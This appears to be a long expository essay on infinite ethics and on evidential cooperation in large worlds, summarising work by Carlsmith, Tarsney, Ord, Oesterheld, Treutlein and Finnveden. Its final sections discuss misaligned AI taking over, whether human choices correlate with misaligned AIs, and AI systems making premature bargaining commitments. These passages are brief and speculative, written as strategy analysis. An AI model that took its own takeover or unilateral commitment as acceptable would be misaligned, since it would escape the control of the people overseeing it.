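| People prevent it and double everyone's welfare | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | ∞ |

The totals are the same, so a theory that compares totals gives no reason to prefer preventing the catastrophe to causing it. If there are also infinitely many bad lives, the total is undefined, and the theory still can't rank the two options. Bostrom called this "infinitarian paralysis" and thought that a theory with this result must be repaired or abandoned. The problem remains even if we doubt that the universe is infinite. *Longtermism in an Infinite World* (Tarsney and Wilkinson, 2023) points out that the mere possibility of an infinite future makes the expected total of every option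 infinite or undefined.

### Comparing outcomes one location at a time

The natural reply is to count only what an action adds or takes away. Bostrom objected that someone who reasons this way has given up on making the world better, since the total never changes, and that the method does not settle how to choose between actions that affect infinitely many people. The first objection doesn't trouble Carlsmith, because helping people seems to him a good enough aim. He thinks the second identifies the hard problem, but comparing totals doesn't solve it either.

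Tarsney and Wilkinson state the reply as a rule called Sum of Differences. The rule compares two outcomes by subtracting the value at each "location" in the second from its value in the first, then adding up the differences. A location might be a person or a point in space and time. If the sum is positive regardless of the order of addition, the first outcome is better. In the table, preventing the catastrophe beats allowing it by 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + …, which is 3. Almost every published proposal for extending this kind of ethics to infinite worlds agrees with the rule, though the proposals differ over what counts as a location.

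A similar rule covers risky choices. In an example from Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022), an earlier version of the chapter, two gambles each give everyone beyond the first three people an equal chance of having value 1 or 0. The first gamble gives those three people an expected total of 3, and the second gives them 2, so the first is better. This holds even if the choice changes what happens to every distant person, as long as it doesn't change their chances. The rule needs to allow for such changes because even small acts have effects that nobody can foresee.

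The rule stops working when an action predictably creates infinite gains and infinite losses. Suppose someone could create infinitely many people with welfare 2 and infinitely many with welfare −1. Whether this is better than creating nobody depends on the order of the list:

- Alternating 2, −1, 2, −1, … gives running totals of 2, 1, 3, 2, 4, 3, which rise without limit. Creating these people looks infinitely good.
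- Following each 2 with three −1s gives 2, 1, 0, −1, 1, 0, −1, −2, which fall without limit. Creating them looks infinitely bad.

Both lists can contain the same people with the same lives. Since the answer depends on the order, Sum of Differences does not rank the two outcomes.

The choice of locations, such as times or people, can also reverse a ranking. Carlsmith adapts a case from a 1995 paper by James Cain, in which infinitely many immortal people start out happy. On day one the first person becomes sad forever, on day two the second does, and so on. On any given day only finitely many people are sad and infinitely many are happy, so the world looks good day by day. But each person is happy for a finite time and then sad forever. *Infinite utility* (2021) treats this as a general conflict between improving things at every time and improving them for every person. Carlsmith favors improving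 them for every person.

Some of these conflicts are unavoidable. Suppose there is one person at every whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative, and everyone then goes up by 1. Everybody is better off, which seems to make the world better. But there is still exactly one person at every level, so anyone who thinks it doesn't matter *who* is at which level must say that nothing has improved. Carlsmith would reject the principle that it doesn't matter who is at which level, though he admits it is hard to give up.

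### Sums over expanding regions

If the problem is the lack of a fixed order, space might supply one. In 1997, the philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed growing a region evenly in all directions from a point. One world is better than another if, from every starting point, the value inside the growing region eventually stays higher by some fixed margin. This works for the people at 2 and −1 if they are evenly mixed, since every large region then has a positive total. Frank Arntzenius later extended the method to risky choices by using the expected value at each location.

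Carlsmith's counterexample is an endless line of utopian planets, spaced 10 light years apart. Suppose someone moves them to 9 light years apart, a change nobody on the planets would notice. A region reaching 900 light years each way then contains about 200 utopias instead of 180, and the gap keeps widening as the region grows. The gap eventually exceeds any finite loss, so on this view moving the planets would justify adding any finite number of worlds full of misery.

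Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, develops a more precise way of adding up infinite sequences. He uses the hyperreals, an extension of the ordinary numbers that includes infinite ones of many different sizes. If ω is the value of 1 + 1 + 1 + …, then 2 + 2 + 2 + … is 2ω, and a sequence that starts with three zeros before the ones begin is worth ω − 3. A local catastrophe therefore shows up as a finite loss from an infinite total. (Ord suggested the idea to Bostrom in 2004, and a version of it appeared in *Infinite Ethics*.)

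However, the order of the values still matters in Ord's method. Swapping finitely many of them leaves the sum unchanged, but rearranging infinitely many can change it. Some sums, such as 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, can be either positive or negative infinite numbers, depending on a technical choice in constructing the hyperreals. For a universe spread through space, the method also needs a central point from which to start adding, and there does not seem to be a physical basis for choosing one. Ord accepts that the theory needs substantial further development before it could work in a realistic universe.

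### Discounts and limits on value

We could also keep the total finite by giving less weight to lives that are further away. Economists often do this with time, and in an infinite universe we would have to do it with space too. If each step away from us halves a life's weight, one happy person at the second position contributes 0.5. Moving her to the first position raises that to 1, and creating a miserable person at the fourth position and every position after it would subtract only 0.25 altogether. The total would then be 0.75, which is more than the original 0.5, so on this view we should create infinitely many miserable people to bring one happy person a step closer.

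Discounting also removes most of the reason to care about the far future. At 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about one 23,000th of a life today. And discounting doesn't always keep the total finite, because welfare might grow as fast as the weights shrink.

Decision theorists have used bounded value, which puts a ceiling on how good a world can be, to avoid infinite expected values. For example, a world with *n* good lives might have value *n* / (*n* + 10 billion). Ten billion lives would then have half the maximum value of 1, and each further life would add less. In an infinite universe, value has already reached the ceiling with or without Earth, so our actions again make no difference to the total. Ord objects that the ceiling also distorts finite choices, because the value of an extra happy life then depends on how many others there are.

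### A universe that is merely huge

A finite universe could still be large enough to make humanity seem insignificant. On an additive view, where the value of a world is the sum of the value of its parts, the universe's size doesn't change how bad a given loss is. Losing eight billion lives is equally bad whether there are no other lives or 10³⁰ of them.

Average utilitarians, who want welfare per person to be as high as possible, reach a less obvious result. Let *N* people elsewhere have average welfare *c*, and let humanity's future add *n* people with average welfare *w*. The future then changes the universal average by

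*n*(*w* − *c*) / (*N* + *n*).

When *N* is enormous, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so options rank by *n*(*w* − *c*). If a trillion people elsewhere have welfare 5, a human future of a billion people at 8 scores 3 billion, while a future of ten people at 9 scores 40. An average utilitarian who ignored the rest of the universe would choose the ten people, but one who counted it would choose the billion, even though that raises the average by only 0.003.

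Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove results of this kind for a wide range of non-additive theories and argue that the real background population may be large enough for them to matter. Arguments from the astronomical size of the future may therefore work for many people who reject additive ethics. However, the background population's average welfare, *c*, is unknown. If *c* were above 3 and humanity's billion people had welfare 3, their existence would lower the overall average, and extinction would be preferable even if they were all glad to be alive. The paper's 2020 version suggests the same approach for infinite universes, provided that the average over a growing region converges to the same value wherever the region starts.

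If each additional flourishing civilization adds less value than the last, losing ours matters less when there are many others. For example, if total value is the square root of the number of flourishing civilizations, the first one adds 1, but adding one to a million others adds only 0.0005. Every other benefit on Earth shrinks by about the same factor, so the order of priorities among them may hardly change, but the attitude to risk does change. Someone with these values would refuse a coin toss between doubling humanity's future and losing it if there were no other civilizations, but would be almost indifferent between accepting and refusing if there were a million others. If she only wanted intelligent life to exist somewhere, human extinction would hardly matter to her with that many others.

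The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics raises the same question in another form. Suppose a quantum event has a 10% chance of causing an AI catastrophe. Under many-worlds, both outcomes occur, and the branches with each outcome have a total weight equal to its quantum probability. The branches with survivors therefore have 90% of the weight, and cutting the risk to 5% raises their share to 95%. Someone who adds up value across branches in proportion to their weight gets the same answer as someone who believes in a single world and maximizes expected value. Survivors in other branches give her no reason to worry less about the risk, because the ordinary calculation already includes them as the 90% chance of survival.

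Someone who only wants humanity to survive in at least one branch would see much less reason to reduce the risk. An average utilitarian who averages only over the people in these branches would too, if survivors are equally well off in each, because a branch without survivors adds nobody to the average. But neither should assume that survivors exist in branches of any significant weight. If the usual way of training advanced AI has a fundamental flaw, that flaw could cause disaster in nearly every branch where people train AI that way.

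### Choosing for many copies

The actions discussed so far each affect only one region. Under evidential decision theory, an infinite universe also makes a choice seem to achieve far more. Carlsmith imagines someone deciding whether to spend $5,000 on saving a life or on a family holiday. If infinitely many near-copies face the same choice and tend to decide alike, donating is evidence that they all donate. The choice then appears to save infinitely many lives and forgo infinitely many holidays.

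With a finite number of copies, this usually leaves the ranking unchanged. If one option is worth *a* in each copy's world and the other is worth *b*, then *N* copies make the totals *Na* and *Nb*, and the larger one is still larger. There are exceptions:

- **Some benefits reach fewer copies.** In Tomasik's model of simulations, every copy can help people nearby, but only unsimulated copies can influence the far future.
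- **Many separate gambles are safer than one.** A cautious person might prefer saving one life for certain to a 1% chance of saving 1,000. If a million copies face independent gambles, choosing the gamble saves about 10 million lives in total, almost without risk, against one million for the safe option.
- **Someone may be unsure which decision theory is right.** The stakes are *N* times larger if evidential decision theory is correct. Carlsmith finds it plausible that even a low probability of this should shift attention towards effects on distant copies, though that depends on how one compares stakes between the two theories.

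Infinitely many copies bring back the ordering problem. If each life saved is a gain of 10 and each holiday given up is a loss of 1, donating produces infinitely many gains and infinitely many losses for different people. Grouping each life with the holiday given up to save it makes donating look infinitely good, but grouping each life with eleven holidays makes it look infinitely bad. Sum of Differences therefore cannot rank even this easy choice. Expanding regions can rank it if the gains and losses from each copy's decision fall close together.

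### What follows for practice

Tarsney and Wilkinson conclude that if our predictable effects are finite, we can reason as if the part of the universe we can affect were all there is. They think this assumption is a good approximation to our actual situation. If so, preventing an AI catastrophe matters as much as it would in a finite universe, and we can conclude this without settling the disputes over rearrangement. The conclusion is weaker for evidential decision theorists, whose choices may have infinite effects through their copies.

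Ordinary causes might also have infinite effects. Carlsmith mentions creating new universes, building computers that can perform infinitely many calculations, and living in a simulation run from a universe with less restrictive physics. Since nobody knows how to compare such options, he suggests trying to reach a wise and technologically mature civilization that could work it out and act on the answer. Bostrom has made a similar suggestion.

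This would support much of the same work as the usual case for reducing AI risk, but the two could differ on how much the size of a future civilization matters. Carlsmith compares a guaranteed galaxy with a 0.00001% chance of a billion galaxies. The gamble yields 100 galaxies on average, so someone who simply adds up happy lives should take it. Someone who mainly wants a civilization capable of understanding infinite ethics might need only one galaxy, and would probably refuse.

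Carlsmith admits that the argument for a wiser civilization is not rigorous. Without a theory for comparing infinite prospects, he cannot show that aiming for such a civilization is better than, say, converting as many people as possible to whichever religion promises the largest heaven. He also wonders whether it is suspicious that the recommendation fits so well with what people worried about the finite future already wanted. A civilization able to do infinite good could presumably also do infinite harm. The argument therefore depends on the civilization becoming wise as well as powerful, and a misaligned AI might have the power without the wisdom.

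## The argument for cooperating with distant civilizations

The argument for evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) dates from 2017. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Caspar Oesterheld extended the evidential argument for cooperating with a near-copy of oneself to cooperating with the inhabitants of a large world.

He starts from a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike each receive a letter and must answer C or D without consulting the others. Answering C gives each of the other 19 people $2, while answering D gives the player $5. D always earns a player $5 more, whatever the others do, but everyone gets $38 if they all answer C and only $5 if they all answer D. A player who expects the others to reach the same answer by the same reasoning therefore has a reason to choose C, an idea Hofstadter called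 superrationality. This reasoning does not come easily to everyone. When Hofstadter ran such a game with friends in 1983, the writer Martin Gardner agonised over it and defected, and another friend tossed a coin.

Oesterheld argues that civilizations scattered across a large world are in much the same position. Suppose an altruist cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little of it remains. She can remove a bit more, which is worth 1 by her standards, or help build a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 by the standards of distant people who value such things. Elsewhere, an art lover lives among great art and widespread suffering, some of which he could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, the altruist's decision to help build the society is evidence that the art lover will relieve suffering, and both get more of what they want.

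### Five premises and their critics

First, the world has to be large enough to contain many such agents. Anyone who thinks that space extends only a little beyond what we can observe, and who rejects the many-worlds interpretation, can reject the argument at this step. Oesterheld replies that even someone who gives a large world only a 50% chance should mostly act as if it exists, because her decision matters far more if it does. This reply fails for an average utilitarian, because she has more influence over average welfare in a small world.

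Second, the argument requires that some of those agents decide as we do. Sceptics say that our decisions correlate only with those of near-copies, who would mostly share our values anyway. Distance helps here, because we have no information about civilizations beyond the horizon, and knowing too much about what others will choose stops our own choices from being evidence about theirs. In one of Oesterheld's cases, a postal worker with an almost perfect record of predicting the answers tells a player that 18 of the 19 others will choose D. Her own choice then gives her almost no new evidence about theirs, so she has no reason left to choose C. People on Earth usually know a good deal about each other, which is one reason he thinks superrationality matters little between them.

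Third, evidence about other people's choices has to count as a reason for acting. Causal decision theorists deny this. In a survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30% favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as causal decision theory recommends, and about 20% favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both. Evidential decision theory (EDT) does count such evidence as a reason, and updateless decision theory also supports cooperating with a near-copy. If many-worlds is true, even a causal decision theorist could accept a weaker version of the argument, because committing herself to cooperate now would cause her successors in later branches to cooperate with each other.

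Fourth, the agents' values have to differ, or there would be nothing to trade. Some moral realists, who believe that moral facts don't depend on what anyone thinks, expect all rational agents to discover those facts and adopt the same values. Oesterheld replies that a decision theory is about how to get what one wants, whatever that is. Twenty sadists who played Hofstadter's game for hours of torture instead of dollars would also do best by their own standards if they all answered C.

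Finally, the agents have to care about what happens in places they will never see. Most people may reject this premise in practice. Oesterheld notes that people who would save a child drowning in a nearby pond often give little to help strangers far away. Some agents also have values that distant civilizations cannot help satisfy. For example, he imagines a species that reasons very well about decisions but cares only about its own kind, whose bodies could not exist under our laws of physics.

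Even when all five conditions hold, cooperation makes sense only if both sides can gain from it. Suppose one ruler wants only paperclips, another wants only staples, and each has 100 tons of steel. Dividing the steel differently would help one exactly as much as it hurts the other, so they can't both gain.

### A compromise worth 7 to each side

Suppose that a civilization can act on its own values, which yields 10 by its own standards and 0 by the other side's. Or it can compromise, which yields 7 by each. With one partner facing the same choice, our values receive these totals:

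| | Partner compromises | Partner acts on its own values |
|---|---|---|
| We compromise | 14 | 7 |
| We act on our own values | 17 | 10 |

Acting on our own values gives us 3 more in either column, so a causal decision theorist does that. A follower of EDT compares expected values that depend on *p*, the chance that the partner compromises if we do, and *q*, the chance that it compromises if we don't. Compromising is worth 7 + 7*p*, and acting on our own values is worth 10 + 7*q*, so compromising is better if *p* − *q* is more than 3/7, or about 43%. If the chances are 80% and 20%, for example, compromising is worth 12.6 and acting on our own values is worth 11.4. If they are 60% and 40%, compromising is worth 11.2 and acting on our own values is worth 12.8.

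Few people would expect so strong a correlation with an alien. But the condition changes when there are many distant agents. Suppose that a billion civilizations share our values and a billion hold the other side's. Our decision to compromise is evidence that more civilizations in both groups compromise. Our values lose 3 from each extra compromise by a civilization that shares them and gain 7 from each one by a civilization in the other group. The loss of 3 from our own compromise is too small to matter.

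| Rise in the chance of compromise, same values | Rise in the chance of compromise, other values | Loss to our values | Gain to our values | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 30 million | 35 million | +5 million |
| 1% | 0.4% | 30 million | 28 million | −2 million |
| 0.0001% | 0.00005% | 3,000 | 3,500 | about +500 |

With equal numbers in the two groups, compromise is better when our correlation with the second group is more than 3/7 of our correlation with the first. Because the result depends only on this ratio, compromise is still better in the last row, where both correlations are 10,000 times weaker than in the first row. Someone can therefore object to the argument by saying that her choice is evidence almost entirely about agents who share her values, but not just by saying that it is very weak evidence about any particular alien.

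The 3/7 threshold depends on the payoffs. If the compromise were worth 9 to each group, a ratio above 1/9 would be enough. If our decisions correlated equally with both groups, any compromise worth more than 5 to each would be the better choice, and our own values would get no special priority. Oesterheld reaches the same conclusion for perfectly correlated agents in symmetrical positions.

ECL differs from Pascal's mugging, although both may involve multiplying a tiny chance by a vast number. In the mugging, a stranger's promise of an enormous reward outweighs the near-certainty that the promise is false. Oesterheld compares ECL to a box of a million balls, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue. Any given ball is probably not blue, but the box almost certainly contains many that are. The comparison with a mugging would be fair for someone who sees a small chance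 that her choice is evidence about everyone and a large chance that it is evidence about nobody, as a person nearly certain of causal decision theory does.

### Cooperation without a particular partner

ECL doesn't require a deal with a particular partner, who would have to be found and might cheat. Oesterheld shows this with a long line of players. Each can either give $5 to the next player or keep $2, and nobody knows their place in the line. The player who receives the $5 can never repay it. But a player who gives has evidence that the player before her, who reasons as she does, gave too, so she can expect $5 if she gives and only $2 if she doesn't.

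A civilization can have reason to help agents who could never help it. It can safely exclude agents who don't cooperate in this way, because cooperators lose nothing if everyone adopts the same rule. Stricter rules are riskier, since agents elsewhere might adopt similar ones that exclude it.

This arrangement can also collapse if the players learn their positions. The first player has nobody before her, so she keeps the $2. The second expects this and keeps hers, and so on down the line. Updateless players would avoid the collapse by sticking to the policy that looked best before anyone learned their position.

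Nobody can benefit by exempting themselves from cooperating. If a player called Dennis reasons his way to a rule under which everyone cooperates except him, the same reasoning would lead another player, Dana, to a rule that exempts her. Pretending to help is useless for the same reason, because a half-hearted effort is evidence that others are making half-hearted efforts too.

A better objection is that real choices aren't clearly divided into compromising and acting on your own values. Distant agents have different options, and it may be unclear which of theirs correspond to which of ours. One answer is to treat the choice as whether to adopt a general policy of helping other cooperators' values wherever that takes few resources. Two civilizations could both face that question even if they had nothing else in common. No one knows how many would frame the choice so abstractly, and the fewer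 that do, the weaker the case for cooperation.

Correlated choices might also have strange effects that nobody could foresee, which worries some people. A civilization can't avoid this risk by ignoring ECL, because that is also a choice, and similar agents will tend to make the same one.

In acausal trade, by contrast, each party cooperates only if it predicts that the other would cooperate in return. Each must therefore predict the other's prediction of itself, which can lead to an infinite regress. Researchers have shown that programs with access to each other's code can sometimes escape this regress and cooperate. ECL relies on the resemblance between agents instead of mutual prediction, so nobody has to model a particular individual. For this reason, Oesterheld thinks humans can take part in ECL, whereas discussions of acausal trade usually concern superintelligent AI.

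Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, doubts that the two can be separated in principle. Real agents are only similar to us, and their situations differ from ours. To know what we can infer about such an agent from our choice, we have to work out what it would conclude in its situation while it tries to do the same for us, which brings back much of the regress. If he is right, ECL avoids this problem only when the resemblance is so close that the inference is obvious.

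### Bargaining without communication

The 7–7 compromise appeals to both sides only if their numbers are not too unequal. Suppose the other side's values are ten times as common as ours, so that ten of every 11 civilizations hold them. If those ten act on their own values, they produce 100 by their own standards, but if all 11 compromise, they produce only 77. The majority would refuse even if every decision were perfectly correlated. A different mix might suit everyone, but the parties cannot meet to agree on one.

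Treutlein treats this as a bargaining problem under incomplete information, in which the players don't know each other's values or options. Each player is a civilization with a "type", which covers both what it values and what it can do for the values of others. The players start with the same probabilities for all types and then update on learning their own. He assumes that value adds up across civilizations, as it does for a total utilitarian but not for an average one. With *n* civilizations, the expected value for a given type is then

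value of its own action + (*n* − 1) × the average value, by its standards, of another civilization's action.

The average weights every other type by its probability. When *n* is large, the first term hardly matters. A type gains from a compromise if the probability-weighted benefits from other types exceed the probability-weighted losses from civilizations of its own type compromising. With payoffs of 10 and 7, this is the 3/7 condition again, with probabilities of types in place of correlations. Doubt about whether a type reasons in the right way lowers its weight.

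Cooperation is harder with few players. In one of Treutlein's examples, there are two equally likely types, and each player can provide 2 to each type or 3 to its own type and nothing to the other. With two perfectly correlated players, cooperating is worth 4 and acting on one's own values is worth 4.5. With ten players, the figures are 20 and 16.5. Each player is certain of its own type, so its own values carry extra weight in a small group.

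Treutlein's first main result is that cooperators must all give the same weights to everyone's values, or they will usually miss gains available to all of them. Suppose one civilization can give up 1 unit of A's value to create 2 of B's, while another can exchange B's value for A's one for one. If the first gives up 1 unit of A's value and the second gives up 1.5 of B's, the totals for A and B both rise by half a unit. Such opportunities disappear only when everyone trades off the values at the same rate.

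The hard part is choosing the weights. Oesterheld suggested scaling everyone's values to have the same variance, so that no one's preferences dominate because of the units used. But Treutlein gives an example in which this lowers one party's payoff from 0 to −1 and raises the other's from 0 to 3, so the first party would do better to stay out.

He prefers the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. Suppose Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each unit spent on Alice's values adds 1 to her total, while spending on Bob's values has diminishing returns in each place. If they act alone, Alice's total is 10 and Bob's is about 3.2. Under the Nash solution, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's values and the rest on Alice's, which raises the totals to about 11.3 and 3.8.

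To coordinate on this solution without talking, distant agents would have to find it an obvious choice, known as a focal point or Schelling point. Treutlein thinks they might, because several sets of plausible axioms lead to it, as do models in which two parties take turns making offers. His Google Scholar searches also found more than ten times as many papers on bargaining models for this solution as for its main rival. But he admits that Nash's fame may partly explain the difference. The papers were also all written by humans, so they may not reflect what other civilizations would find obvious.

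### What the model can prove

If no one can enforce a deal, each party must also want to keep it. In a Nash equilibrium (a different idea from the Nash bargaining solution), players treat each other's choices as fixed. Since distant civilizations cannot affect each other, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to act on their own values. Treutlein instead uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's *dependency equilibrium*, a shared set of beliefs about what everyone will do and how their choices are correlated. These beliefs form an equilibrium if no party would expect a better outcome on learning that it had chosen a different option.

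Treutlein proves that any arrangement at least as good for every type as the Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. The Nash bargaining solution therefore qualifies if "no deal" means that everyone acts on their own values. So cooperation at a distance is at least consistent with every party doing what is best according to EDT. But many other compromises are also dependency equilibria, as is universal selfishness, and the theorem doesn't show which of these distant agents expect.

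That would take facts about real agents, which the model needs as inputs: how common each type is, what it can do for others and how closely its decisions match ours. Treutlein doesn't address where such correlations come from. He also assumes that everyone starts from the same probabilities, and is unsure how much of ECL would hold without that assumption. An experiment couldn't settle the underlying dispute about rationality either. Oesterheld points out that if someone won money by cooperating with an exact copy of themselves, a causal decision theorist would reply that the copy would have cooperated anyway, so defecting would have paid more.

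What the model can do without data is show which unknowns matter most. In one set of examples there are two types, and each may think that its own values are the more common. The gains from the Nash solution, compared with no cooperation, depend heavily on how likely each type thinks it is that another civilization holds the other values. Treutlein's formulas give these figures:

| Chance that another civilization has the other values | Gain if value grows as the square root of resources | Gain if value grows as their logarithm, with a billion units each |
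|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

In the square-root case, halving the chance from 50% to 25% removes almost seven eighths of the gain, because the other type's help is less likely to exist and each type has less reason to offer help. The decline is slower with logarithmic value, because even a small share of a huge stock of resources achieves a lot for values that would otherwise get nothing. Whether ECL's benefit is large or negligible may therefore depend on how quickly returns diminish for distant agents' values.

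A compromise can also fail because some of the parties would do better without the rest. In one example, three civilizations get 3 each by acting alone, and the first two can get 5 each by cooperating with each other. The Nash solution gives the third 5.67, even though it can do little for the others, and gives the first two only 4.33 each, so those two would rather leave and cooperate with each other.

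Treutlein proves that, if value adds up across civilizations, there is always some outcome that no group would want to leave. But this assumes that a group that leaves expects the outsiders to make whatever efficient agreements are worst for it. If it expects them to act on their own values instead, there may be no stable outcome. In his example, three civilizations get 5, 5 and 15 if each acts on its own values. The first two can get 8 each by pursuing a goal they share, which leaves the third with at most 5. The first two will not accept less than 8 each and the third will not accept less than 15, but no combination of actions provides all three amounts. A civilization that wanted to cooperate would then have to guess which groups the others were going to form, as well as what they valued.

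## What distant cooperation would change in AI strategy

Treutlein's model takes the correlations between civilizations as inputs, so anyone who wants to act on ECL has to guess them. *Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs*, an introduction to ECL, calls it a crucial consideration for doing the most good. Lukas Finnveden's guesses in *Implications of ECL* (2023) suggest a more modest effect on most priorities. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, but wrote in a personal capacity.

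His list is for people with universe-wide values, meaning values on which distant effects would outweigh local ones if a choice had large enough effects far away. It also applies to people who hold such values alongside others, as he thinks most do. His main estimates are:

| Question | Finnveden's estimate |
|---|---|
| Weight on other people's universe-wide values, compared with one's own | At least 10% |
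| Weight on the values of random aliens or misaligned AIs | Probably no more than half |
| Fall in the value of preventing extinction from causes other than AI | Less than half |
| Fall in the value of preventing AI takeover | Less than half |
| Rise in the value of making misaligned AI treat alien civilizations better | 1.5 to 10 times |

These are one person's judgments, and he says he isn't particularly confident in any of them.

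### Other people's values

Suppose two factions on Earth are competing for influence over the future. A supporter of faction A can join the struggle or work on something both factions want, such as preventing a catastrophe. On some distant planet, a supporter of faction B probably faces the same choice. If A's supporter works on the shared goal, A loses a little influence on Earth, but her choice is evidence that B's supporter does the same, which helps A on the distant planet. Their work also makes both planets safer.

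Finnveden accepts this argument but doubts that it matters much for the rivalries people usually worry about, such as those between AI companies or between the United States and China. Those rivalries are not mainly disputes over universe-wide values, and his own opinions about them depend mostly on who is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

The best case he can find on Earth is the division between people who want to fill the future with good things and people who mainly want to prevent suffering. Members of both groups have thought about ECL in similar ways, which makes a correlation between them more plausible. He suggests that they help each other when doing so requires little sacrifice, and avoid actions that would badly damage the other group's aims. He also suggests that they choose their work a little more by what they are good at and a little less by which values it serves.

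The 10% figure comes from two opposing arguments. The case for cooperating is almost the same whatever someone's values are, so accepting it seems to be equally good evidence about people who share those values and people who don't, which would justify equal weights. But a decision may be better evidence about people who resemble the decision-maker, and shared values may be part of that resemblance. Finnveden averages over his uncertainty and concludes that his choices are at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his. At exactly 10%, he should give up 1 unit of what he values only if the other group gains more than 10 units of what it values. The compromise worth 7 to each side would not qualify, because it needed a ratio of 43%.

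### Alien civilizations

He treats aliens separately from humans because human values are easier to identify and promote. We know that evolved minds can come to hold them, and we can support the people who do. We can only guess at what aliens value, for example that they would like more space and prefer cooperative neighbours.

In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden derives the last estimate in the table by comparing helping our own values with helping those of a random distant civilization. He first estimates how much we would care about helping that civilization's values without ECL. He gives a one-third chance that his own values are simple, such as a concern for pleasure, and guesses that a third of civilizations would share them. If his values are complex instead, he would value a benefit to aliens at 10% of a benefit to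 himself. The weighted average is about 18%.

To see what ECL adds, suppose that 18 of every 100 civilizations share our values and the other 82 share none of them. Suppose also that our choice raises the chance of a matching choice by 3 percentage points in the first group and 1 point in the second, in line with Finnveden's guess of one third for the correlation ratio.

- If we help our own values by *x*, we should expect 0.54 more civilizations among the 18 to do the same, which is worth 0.54*x* to us. Among the 82, more civilizations help themselves, which is worth nothing to us.
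- If we help a random civilization by 1 unit, we should expect 1.36 more civilizations to help random ones. Each such act is worth 0.18 to us, for a total of about 0.245.

The two options are equally good when *x* is about 0.45. A benefit to a random civilization is therefore worth about 45% as much as a benefit to our own values, which is about 2.5 times the 18% it would be worth without ECL. In general, if *f* is the overlap in values and *r* is the correlation ratio, ECL raises this weight from *f* to *f* + *r*(1 − *f*).

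Finnveden calls his inputs "terrible" and allows for better ones by giving a range of 1.5 to 10. A tenfold increase would require, for example, an overlap of 10% and equal correlation with everyone. The calculation leaves out civilizations that care only about their own surroundings and those run by misaligned AI, on the assumption that our choices are not evidence about theirs. It also assumes that other civilizations have similar opportunities to help each other, an assumption he considers shaky.

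The same weights limit how much ECL can reduce the importance of preventing human extinction. Even if aliens were certain to settle all the space an extinct humanity left, with a weight of 45% on their values, extinction would still lose 55% of what was at stake, compared with 82% without ECL. Aliens would probably not reach all of that space, so the real reduction is smaller.

A civilization could benefit from caring slightly less about its own extinction. In Finnveden's example, distant aliens who share our values shift some effort from other dangers to AI. Their risk of AI takeover falls by 0.1 percentage points, and their risk of extinction from other causes rises by 0.1001 points. This makes them slightly less likely to survive, but in about one case in a thousand they leave their neighbours empty space instead of space held by a misaligned AI. If enough civilizations do this, each set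 of values may gain more from the space its neighbours leave empty than it loses from its own lower chance of survival.

ECL might also make reducing suffering a higher priority, though Finnveden is less sure of this change and has thought about it less than anything else on the list. Many kinds of creatures could agree that suffering is bad, while a good future might depend on many peculiarly human tastes. If ten times as many agents share someone's view of suffering as share her view of a good future, and their choices correlate with hers half as strongly on average, ECL makes reducing suffering five times as valuable to her.

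### Whether human choices are evidence about AI choices

Misaligned AIs might also control much of a large world, and many could have universe-wide values. Finnveden is more doubtful about cooperating with them than with evolved aliens. Evolved creatures probably have minds more like ours, and before they build advanced AI they face decisions like ours about how to build it. An AI that has already taken control must instead decide what to do with its galaxies.

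The difference in circumstances matters less if the choice is whether to adopt a general policy of helping other cooperators. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden counts adopting such a policy as an action, and a human and an AI could both adopt it even though they would carry it out in completely different ways.

But a superintelligence might know so much about how species like ours behave that its own decision would give it no new evidence about what we would decide. This is less of a problem with evolved aliens at our stage. Finnveden leaves open that he might, on reflection, find cooperating with misaligned AIs just as reasonable as cooperating with evolved aliens.

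Even then, his estimate of 1.5 to 10 times would not change much. He does not expect civilizations controlled by misaligned AIs to be much more numerous than those with evolved values. Adding a group of similar size that we have less reason to cooperate with would at most double the value of treating distant civilizations well.

If humans do correlate with such AIs, a takeover on Earth would be slightly less bad, because the AI might promote values that cooperative AIs elsewhere share. Finnveden expects this to reduce the value of preventing takeover by less than half. He would be surprised if a random AI's values deserved more than half the weight of ours, and the AI might not have universe-wide values or cooperate at a distance. He adds that ECL also makes human extinction slightly less bad. For people focused on the far future, the main alternative to preventing takeover is preventing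 extinction from other causes, so the two adjustments partly cancel when comparing these priorities.

A more ambitious idea is to shape AI so that, if it ends up misaligned, distant misaligned AIs would approve of its values. Finnveden calls this topic "very gnarly" because it is hard to tell which changes would do more good than harm.

### What to leave until later

Most decisions about ECL can wait, because a later civilization should know far more about which values exist elsewhere and will decide what to do with whole galaxies. For now, Finnveden thinks, people can concentrate on handing the future to a civilization capable of making those decisions well. He identifies two kinds of mistake that might prevent that civilization from making them.

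One risk is premature commitment. Suppose two AIs have to divide a galaxy, and one binds itself to fight unless it gets 80%. The other must then accept 20% or go to war. Each therefore has a reason to commit first, perhaps before thinking carefully. If both commit to taking 80%, they fight. Even parties who have never met could enter such a commitment race if each expected the other to predict its commitments. Finnveden suggests that ECL might discourage these gambles, since they risk leaving everyone worse off. That would be a reason to spread knowledge of ECL.

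The other mistake is learning too much too early. Under every formal decision theory devised so far, learning something can leave an agent worse off. In counterfactual mugging, for example, a follower of EDT refuses to pay because it has seen the coin land tails. Similarly, if an AI found out what distant civilizations had chosen before it had settled how to make such decisions, it could lose a bargain it would have wanted. Thinking carelessly about these dangers might itself lead someone into them, so it might be best to keep early AI systems away from the subject until they and we understand it better.

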